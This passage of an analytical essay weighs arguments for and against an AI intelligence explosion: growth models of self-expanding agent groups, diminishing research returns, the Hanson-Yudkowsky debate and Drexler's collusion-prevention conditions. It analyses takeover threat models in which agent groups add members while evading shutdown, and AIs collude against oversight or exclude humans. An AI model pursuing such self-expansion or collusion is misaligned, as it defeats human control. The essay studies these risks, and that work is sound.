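That would be a mistake, because the group shares the reward for success as well as the work. With κ at 0.5, the 29 separate groups each succeed 10 per cent of the time and together add about 23 agents per round. Merging doubles their success rate to 20 per cent. Each success still adds one agent for every two members, so the merged group adds an average of about 46 agents per round, just enough to replace its losses. Merging therefore produces a group gain of about 23 new agents per round, even though it produces none in the amount of work.

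Reinvestment is equally necessary. The new agents join later attempts, so growth raises the group's success rate, which leads to more growth. Both meanings of "compound" therefore apply to this model.

Above the threshold, growth is slow at first. According to the equation, with κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, a group of 500 takes 166 rounds to reach 1,000. The next doubling takes 47 rounds and the one after that takes 29. The first doubling takes five and a half months if a round lasts a day, or nearly 14 years if a round lasts a month.

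The percentage growth rate rises as the group grows, but only up to a limit, because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. In this example the population can never grow by more than 40 per cent per round, so growth eventually settles into an ordinary exponential. That limit is remote, since with g at 0.035 the group would need about 315 million agents to succeed even half the time, a number that happens to be close to Karnofsky's estimate.

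The group also grows only in number, while each agent stays as capable as before. The model covers only the task of adding members, and a group that succeeds at it need not be good at anything else. Showing that a growing population would become decisive requires Karnofsky's further argument that enough human-level agents could outmatch everybody else.

### Testing the assumptions

The critical size is extremely sensitive to g, because g appears in the exponent. Doubling g to 0.07 lowers the critical size to about 86, while halving g to 0.0175 raises it to about 13,400. The table shows how other changes to the same example affect the result. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the three cases in which useful work no longer rises in proportion to group size, and the remaining figures follow from their equations.

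| Change to the example | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| g doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| g halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Success rate with 16 agents is 12 per cent instead of 10 | 244 |
| Each success adds half as many agents | 1.7 million |
| Share lost rises by 2 per cent with each doubling | 1,200 |
| Share lost rises by 5 per cent with each doubling | None; every group shrinks |
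| Useful work rises as group size to the power 0.72 | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off | 550 |
| Useful work peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | 761, but groups above 2,610 shrink |

A large group may be easier to notice and shut down than a small one, so the convenient assumption of a constant loss rate may be wrong. Crawley and Tanaka mention this possibility as a natural extension of the model. In the table, if the share lost rises by only 2 per cent when the group doubles, from 10 per cent to 10.2 per cent, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,200. At 5 per cent, losses grow faster than the benefits of cooperation and no group is large enough to expand.

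The model also assumes that resources never become scarce, so κ stays the same however many agents there are. If scarcity halved κ from the start, the group would need a success rate of 40 per cent, and the threshold would rise from hundreds of agents to about 1.7 million. If κ instead fell only as the population grew, a group could pass the threshold, expand for a while, and stop when additions no longer exceeded losses. A real population would have to stop growing at some size, which the model does not predict.

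The result depends most on the assumption that additions are proportional to group size. This is reasonable if one success lets every member add agents at the same time. But suppose each success added only eight agents whatever the group's size, which is what a group of 16 gains when κ is 0.5. Any group of more than 80 agents would then shrink even if every attempt succeeded. A group of 463, for example, loses about 46 agents per round. Larger groups would be worse off, which is the reverse of what Crawley and Tanaka found.

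Cooperation may also be less efficient than in the main example, because members may duplicate one another's work. Economists include this in models of research as a duplication penalty. If useful work rises only as the group's size to the power 0.72, the threshold increases to 1,714 agents, but a large enough group still grows. Conversely, if agents could reuse one another's discoveries so well that useful work rose with the square of their number, the effect would be the same as doubling g, and about 86 agents would be enough.

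A communication bottleneck is more serious because it can prevent growth. For example, all the agents might depend on one coordinator or one system for checking results. Crawley and Tanaka model a group whose useful work levels off as its size passes the low thousands. The threshold rises only to about 550, but the success rate can never exceed about 23 per cent, little more than the 20 per cent needed. If g were below about 0.026, no group would grow. When they let congestion reduce total useful work, growth requires g above about 0.033, and their example has 0.035. They note that this case applies only if the group cannot avoid congestion by leaving some members idle or splitting up.

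The equation also describes averages, and a typical group may do worse. At a success rate of 20 per cent, a group of 463 agents would be expected to succeed in one round out of five. With κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, it would grow by 40 per cent in that round and shrink by 10 per cent in each of the other four, ending with about 425 members. The average holds steady only because a few lucky groups grow very large. To keep its size, a typical group would need a success rate of about 24 per cent, which requires about 1,900 agents. The difference would be smaller if each round added and removed fewer agents.

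These tests do not undermine the basic mechanism. If cooperation raises the success rate and every member shares the benefit, a group can grow even when its members would dwindle alone. But the tests do not support any particular threshold. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and say it does not establish whether present groups of agents are near a takeoff point. Their fits to one software-security benchmark, each based on only three group sizes, give values of g from 0.025 to 0.069. Across that range, the threshold in their example would fall from about 1,780 to about 88.

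Better estimates would require tests of much larger groups. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", in which developers enlarge groups gradually in a controlled setting and measure the success rate at each size. They also want developers to repeat the measurements for every new model, because modest improvements in the agents can greatly reduce the critical size. In their example, if 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90.

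## The case for diminishing returns

The arguments for an intelligence explosion and for compounding capability in groups of cooperating AI agents both depend on gains producing further gains. If each improvement in AI requires far more resources than the one before, reinvestment slows down however many agents take part. Thorstad makes this case in *Philosophical Studies*, where he gives five reasons to expect growth to slow and then responds to Chalmers and Bostrom.

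### The burden of proof

Defenders of the intelligence explosion often have in mind machines at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people, and ordinary growth takes a long time to get that far. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most models therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising until the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad considers such growth so unlikely to begin with that only strong evidence could make it credible.

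Fast growth often stops, so evidence that growth is fast today would not be enough to show that it will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

One reader of an online summary of the paper commented that accelerating growth is the historical norm. Some analyses of the world economy find hyperbolic growth over the very long run, so forecasting more of it would need no extraordinary evidence. But population growth was part of that history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size. A larger population produced more ideas, which made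 it possible to feed more people. That loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children. AI might restore it, since a company can turn revenue or better software directly into more AI workers, but the historical trend is not evidence that it will.

Another reader asked why the growth must last, when a few days of it might be enough for machines to surpass people. Someone in the thread answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The two sides have different thresholds in mind. Machines could surpass people, or do ten years of research in one year, with much less than a thousandfold increase in intelligence, and this weaker claim needs less evidence than the claim of a thousandfold increase.

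### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars spent on drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by United States regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

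His main evidence from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher pay is not counted as more research effort. Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, suits this method because the growth rate stayed fairly steady for decades. A constant number of researchers could have sustained that rate if they had stayed equally productive, but the industry needed 18 times as many in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7 per cent a year. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity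 halved about every 13 years.

AI research has also used up some easy ideas, which can't be discovered again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

Thorstad concedes that part of the problem comes from human limits. Scientists spend longer and longer learning what is already known in their field, and AI systems have much less trouble with that. But easy discoveries run short no matter who does the research, and even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds.

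A reader commenting on the online summary replied that progress can speed up even as each step gets harder, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. In the Moore's law figures, for example, chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014, while the effort needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. If this continues and the next doubling takes two years, the time for later ones depends on how research effort changes.

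| Doubling of chip capacity | Effort stays constant | Effort rises by its starting amount each time | Effort doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 27 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 3rd | 31 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 7th | 54 months | 8 months | 26 days |
| 25th | 50 years | 24 months | 1.6 minutes |

With constant effort, progress slows much as Thorstad expects. If each hardware doubling lets AI researchers run twice as fast or in twice the numbers, effort also doubles, far more than the 14 per cent rise needed to offset the growing difficulty. In the middle case, AI's value to research grows far more slowly than its hardware improves. Progress becomes about three times faster, then slows to its original pace by the 25th doubling. This resembles the brief spurt that Thorstad's view allows for.

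Chip capacity will not double in 1.6 minutes, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to build factories. But it does show that the 18-fold figure cannot rule out acceleration unless something also limits the growth of research effort. Drug research is a poor guide because new drugs do not create more drug researchers. Tadepalli's model of AI research includes rising difficulty, and progress still became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of the simulations.

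### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad borrows a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. He expects AI research to meet many such obstacles. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time, and they may already be close to finding the best versions. Better hardware requires mines, power supplies and manufacturing plants, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

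Growing research effort does not remove this objection, because a million AI researchers who need the same factory will wait for it just as one would, unless they find a way to do without it. But the maximum speed of progress could still be high. Progress at ten times the present rate would bring a decade of advances every year, which Ord considers potentially dangerous even if the growth curve keeps its ordinary shape. A bottleneck that allowed this rate would prevent progress from accelerating without limit but still permit an intelligence explosion in the broader sense.

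Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI systems could shorten the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, towards zero, because some steps take a minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the rounds get shorter, become a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

Physical limits would cause the levelling off. According to Thorstad, the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects cause problems. Packing more transistors into the same area also takes more power, which can overheat the chip. He infers that every route to better AI will eventually meet such obstacles, and that growth will slow while people look for ways around them.

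Few defenders would deny that a ceiling exists. Ord lists several, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the available training data and the output of a single star. The lowest ceiling might stop an explosion well short of the limits of intelligence. Extra research effort cannot change a law of physics, so this objection also stands, but its importance depends on how far the ceiling lies above human ability. If capability grew by many factors of ten before stopping, an explosive model would describe most of that growth correctly. The end of Moore's law is weak evidence about how far away the ceiling is, because much of the expected improvement would come from software.

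### Chollet on environment and civilisation

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a machine's surroundings limit what it can achieve. In his view, intelligence is always an ability to cope with a particular kind of situation. A human brain suits a human body and upbringing, and would probably do badly in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities. Most of what an educated adult can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions that other people created, so a much better brain in the same surroundings might achieve only a little more.

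Chollet concludes that civilisation, rather than any single mind, improves itself, and it has done so for a long time without an intelligence explosion. Science gives scientists better instruments and mathematics, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet in Chollet's judgement physics advanced about as far between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. He attributes this to obstacles that grow in any large system, including harder problems and the difficulty of keeping everyone informed.

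Environment cannot be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home still never learns algebra. Language models also start with much of what civilisation has written down. And if collective effort produces discoveries, a hundred million AI workers would add greatly to it. Chollet's argument is therefore much stronger against Good's single machine, which redesigns itself alone, than against a large population of agents working in the world. He is still right that such a population would have to wait for experiments, however clever its members were.

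His comparison of two half-centuries of physics has a different weakness. It requires measuring how much physics each period produced, and physicists have no agreed unit for this.

### The same progress on different scales

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The strength of this reason also depends on how intelligence is measured. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

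Some of those straight lines come from the choice of scale. Chess researchers use Elo ratings, and Ord points out that a rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On the basic measure, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any given opponent. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. The same game results can therefore show a program improving linearly in Elo, at 400 points per decade, and exponentially on the basic measure.

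Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure on which AI shows consistent exponential growth. A prominent candidate now is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Tadepalli, it has doubled every four to seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats each doubling as a doubling of capability, which would make AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030.

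The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a much less dramatic picture. To produce it, the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty, reaching 50 per cent when the two are equal. The zero point and unit size are conventions, so GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the paper's scale and 150 on the published index. Epoch fixes the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes.

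Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. By their central estimate, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, from any starting point. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so that increase equals a little over eight months of progress. This looks like a clear case of the slow growth that Thorstad describes.

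However, Ho and colleagues also found that the scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. If both estimates hold, ten times the compute adds the same 0.39 units to the capability score and multiplies the horizon by about four. These figures are rough, since the compute estimate comes from only three model families, but the same improvement can look like steady progress when measured by capability score and explosive progress when measured by time horizon.

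The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that neither scale measures capability. It gives a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. The essay's simpler explanation is that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with how hard it is for them, so steady gains in a model's ability would appear as exponential gains in its horizon.

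The ECI has a similar problem, because its even spacing depends on the S-shaped curve and on the assumption that every test follows the same one. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would space the models differently. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the index is a better guide to the general pace of progress than the time horizon because it covers more than coding, but concedes that no score on it marks human ability.

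More curve-fitting is unlikely to settle whether returns are diminishing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed, whereas METR's fits had placed it far in the future. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are and offered no forecast of their own. METR has since reported longer time horizons than any in the data they used.

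Ord shows that some conclusions depend less on the choice of scale than others. If a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, so switching between them cannot create or remove a mathematical singularity, though it can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Other changes of scale can create a singularity. If a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though the machine has only reached 100 per cent reliability on a certain set of tasks. An infinite time horizon would likewise leave room for systems that solve much harder problems.

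In the dispute about returns, an improved AI should be measured by how much research it can do. Tadepalli observes that the level of technology "has no natural units" and works with ratios of growth rates, which don't depend on the choice of units. On this approach, intelligence can rise slowly with computing power while research effort rises quickly, because the same hardware that makes one model slightly better can also run many more copies of it. Thorstad's fifth reason holds only if the extra copies add little, or if the research needs abilities that no number of copies can supply.

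### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's proportionality thesis links intelligence to the ability to design intelligent systems, and his evidence for it is the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example also fails when restated in terms of design ability alone, because it is unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, or whether his lead over an average person in design ability was small.

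The point about Turing's machines matters less now that AI systems write much of the software used to build their successors. But Thorstad's objection that one early success is little evidence about later generations still applies.

Bostrom supposes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people apply roughly constant effort, a rate he considers in line with Moore's law and past improvements in software. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, then recalcitrance, the effort that each unit of improvement requires, must fall in inverse proportion to capability. Once the system adds its own effort, growth becomes hyperbolic, and capability in his example reaches infinity at month 18.

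Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads the history. Effort was not constant, because the industry needed 18 times as much by 2014, and the doubling was in hardware capacity, which is different from intelligence. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's own model would not produce even exponential growth.

The correction about effort does little by itself to weaken Bostrom's argument. While effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Bloom and colleagues measure the effort behind each percentage gain, which can rise even as the effort behind each unit falls. If capability were measured in transistors, and the machine's own research effort grew in proportion to them, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth after the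 correction.

Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on whether an AI's contribution to research grows much more slowly than its hardware. The history of chips cannot show how fast that contribution grows, because people did nearly all of the research.

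## The case that power would stay divided among many agents

AI could improve very quickly without any one system or company getting far ahead of the rest. Hanson took this position in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their word for a sudden leap in capability). Hanson expected rapid change and forecast a world economy that doubles within a year, but he doubted that a single AI could go from obscurity to ruling the world in a few weeks, mostly by its own efforts.

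### Hanson on shared innovation

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret, uses each round of tools to build the next, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He compares it with the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

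Hanson makes a similar point about cities. Land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. But cities work well only when many details fit together, so nobody worries that a theorist will discover the formula for a perfect city and use the profits to conquer the world. He thinks minds also depend on many details fitting together.

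Hanson calls the small, separable parts of an AI its content and the basic design its architecture. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards, they can buy or copy most of one another's improvements and the whole industry advances together. One project would need a series of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had to leave the industry behind. Hanson calculated that 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective. He considered this nowhere near enough, since he thought an AI would need about 60 doublings to grow from insignificance to world domination. Yudkowsky replied that once an AI reached a critical point, becoming a hundred to a million times better could give it advanced nanotechnology, which would bring further gains. Hanson's 20 insights would reach the top of that range,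 so they disagreed about how much growth a takeover required as well as how likely it was.

Hanson was still sceptical in 2023. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he objected that a foom requires a method of self-improvement that is far faster than any before it, works on a wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade content at all, because systems with different architectures would store what they learned in incompatible forms. Hanson answered that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they are more interested in writing papers, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards. Later experience supports Hanson on the importance of small improvements. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs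 like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But developers don't necessarily share small improvements. A company can keep many minor tricks secret, and rivals may find them harder to copy than one big idea that fits in a research paper.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Its lead tends to grow if earlier wins help it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead tends to shrink if information leaks, if firms need one another's products, or if they own shares in one another. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors. He attributed the smaller gaps in farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor can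 turn its output into a resource for the next round.

Leaks let rivals copy a leading project, but how close this keeps them depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every month and rivals copy each improvement three months later. The leader stays eight times ahead. If capability doubles every week and copying still takes three months, or 13 doublings, the leader stays about 8,000 times ahead. Leaks would then keep rivals close only if copying also sped up. It might, since rivals would have AI to help them copy.

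Falling prices also spread capability. If computing costs keep falling at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, an AI workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They expect routine cognitive work to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for adversarial work such as cyber-defence. That work may require the best models available, so a country that could buy six-year-old AI cheaply might still be unable to defend itself against the newest models.

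AI could also weaken an older reason for dividing control. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could change where control works best, because it can record local knowledge that people used to carry in their heads and can process far more information. If a central planner could collect and use this knowledge, leaving decisions to many separate owners would lose some of its advantage.

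Even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, AIs as a group might surpass people. Yudkowsky argued that AIs with no concern for humans could easily agree to exclude them from the legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing humans would put those institutions at risk. He expected unproductive humans to keep a tiny share of an enormous income. For example, if people owned a thousandth of an economy that had grown a millionfold, their share would be a thousand times today's entire output. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* questions how long their property rights would last, since keeping people alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources. It also points out that farming peoples took land from nomads by force.

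### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes the assumption that extremely capable AI has to be an agent with broad goals of its own. He proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform particular tasks, such as translating text, designing machines, or developing new services. As AI tools gradually automate AI research, recursive self-improvement happens across a network of developers and tools. No system has to redesign itself, and people can still decide what the network should build. Together the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without all working towards one goal.

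Drexler expects this network to reach superintelligent levels of performance before anyone builds a strongly self-modifying agent. Such an agent would therefore enter a world that already had comparable capabilities, and it would lack the head start that UberTool needed. He still warns that the services could help malicious people or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he says researchers need to study how to stop a system of services from starting to behave like an agent.

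Many separate systems would not keep power divided if they secretly worked together. Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent this, at least among AIs that answer questions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives a summary of his argument, which says that collusion tends to become harder as the systems become more varied, more adversarial and more numerous. The conditions that favour collusion are therefore:

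- The systems have similar capabilities.
- They know similar things.
- They are in similar situations.
- They have similar roles, which do not set them against one another.
- There are few of them.

None of these is strictly necessary for collusion, but each makes it easier. Developers can remove several at once by using auditors, competing systems, specialists and "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Drexler thinks developers will often have practical reasons to do so anyway.

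Many systems together can provide a reliable check even if each is quite untrustworthy, provided there are enough of them and they decide independently. Suppose several systems review a dangerous plan, one honest report is enough to stop it, and each reviewer independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. With two reviewers, the chance that both keep quiet is 81 per cent. With 50, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only about 0.5 per cent.

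Drexler concludes that collusion is avoidable, which is weaker than predicting that people will avoid it. A careful laboratory can choose its reviewers and control what they say to each other. Nobody has that control over agents that belong to thousands of companies and deal with one another across the internet, although the variety of their owners and tasks may offer some of the same protection against collusion.

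### A society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept much of the claim that cooperating agents compound their capability. They argue that intelligence has always been social and that past "intelligence explosions" came from new forms of cooperation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. They say the Sumerian accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe who used it, in the sense that he could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

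Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent with a difficult problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could form its own group, which would dissolve after solving that part. They imagine billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. Their account therefore includes both a group gain and reinvestment.

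Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through the cooperation, competition and conflict of its inhabitants. They reject the picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself until it controls everything. Hanson used cities to argue that complex things improve gradually, but Evans and colleagues use them to argue that even explosive growth need not have a centre.

However, a group of many minds can act as one. Evans and colleagues themselves observe that a corporation or state has a collective agency that no member fully controls. Earlier forms of cooperation also did not always leave power evenly divided, since they helped one species of primate gain power over all the others. Even if the next intelligence explosion is social, one society of agents could come to dominate the rest.

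Evans and colleagues want institutions to prevent this. They doubt that the usual way of making a model behave well, training it on people's judgements of its answers, can work for billions of agents, and they compare it to a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents fill roles with known rules, much as a court has a judge, lawyers and a jury regardless of who holds those positions. Government and private AI systems would check each other. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the executive branch's risk assessments were constitutional.

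People would first have to build these institutions. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) agree that managing relations between many agents is essential, but argue that more capable agents do not automatically cooperate well. They imagine restaurant-booking AIs that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurant AIs that respond by overbooking. Each system does its job, but with none in charge, the evening ends with empty tables in restaurants that are officially full. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and customs take months or years to catch up.

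Some advocates of divided power accept that keeping it divided will take work. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center urges funders to shift their attention from centralised general intelligence to tools for cooperation, citing Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence and suggests that effort now going into a single well-behaved AI could support an alternative.

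### Copies of one model

Firms and people differ in their knowledge, habits and interests, but a million AI agents might all be copies of one model. Even models from rival companies may be quite alike. A contributor to the online discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that joining language models together adds little, because they learn from very similar text and know the same things. Similar agents may also fail to check one another. If the 50 reviewers of the dangerous plan were copies that always made the same choice, the chance that they all kept quiet would be 90 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

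Hanson could answer that agents don't need different minds to have different interests. Economists often model people as identical, and these people can still compete if they own different things. Two copies of one model that managed money for rival firms would bargain against each other. This answer works only if each copy serves its owner. If the copies shared an aim of their own and put it above their instructions, working for different firms would not make them compete.

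Drexler could answer that developers don't have to use copies where independence matters. They could train one system to design a product and a different one to test it. Copying can even help with oversight, because an auditor can restart a saved copy many times and see how it behaves in different circumstances, which makes some kinds of deception risky. But training several models separately costs more than giving one model several sets of instructions, and the cheaper option may not provide the differences in knowledge and ability that Drexler's argument relies on.

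Evans and colleagues could answer that an agent's role matters more than its identity. They describe even a single model's reasoning as a debate among different perspectives, so copies in different roles might disagree usefully. But human courts also bar judges from cases in which they have a personal interest, so they don't rely on roles alone. A better answer is Evans and colleagues' proposal that governments use AI systems with distinct values, which developers would build in explicitly. An auditor would then have different goals, as well as a different job, from the system it audited.

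Similarity among agents also weakens the argument that cooperation compounds their capability, because the agents that can most easily act together may have the least to learn from one another. The most powerful group would combine varied knowledge with a common aim, as a well-run company does with its engineers, lawyers and salespeople.

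## Whether returns to AI research can sustain acceleration

Economists use Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth to compare how fast research effort grows with how fast new ideas become harder to find. Several researchers have since adapted the model to AI.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match it about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Let L be the amount of research labour. In Jones's model:

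improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ is the duplication penalty. At a λ of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.62, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β is the depletion rate, which determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

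growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays constant and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. In this model, software can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if companies keep adding researchers.

AI that could do all the research would remove the need to hire. The labour available would then be the amount of computing hardware, C, multiplied by efficiency, A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord puts C × A in place of L, which gives:

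growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With hardware fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers produce 1.62 times as much, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.41, so growth becomes about 15 per cent faster. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about ten and a half months, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than six years. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the same thousandfold rise takes about 20 years.

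The agents in this example waste much of their effort and produce no group gain, yet their progress still accelerates because λ exceeds β, which can happen even when λ is well below 1. Conversely, if agents never duplicated work, λ would be 1, but their progress would still slow if β were 1.2. An intelligence explosion therefore does not require a group of agents to achieve more than the sum of what its members could achieve alone.

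Ord notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the labour to make each agent more intelligent.

Papers on this subject define r differently. In work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, r is the ratio λ/β. In Ord's paper, r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Under both definitions, progress accelerates when r exceeds one, but the values of r can differ. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.15, Eth and Davidson's r is 4 and Ord's is 1.45.

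### Estimates from past research

The ratio λ/β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. This works because, in Jones's model, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as effort if effort grows at a steady rate.

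Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that returns to AI research could be high enough to produce a runaway feedback loop without additional chips. Tadepalli compares their estimated range with his own estimate and with others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Subject | Central value of λ/β | Range |
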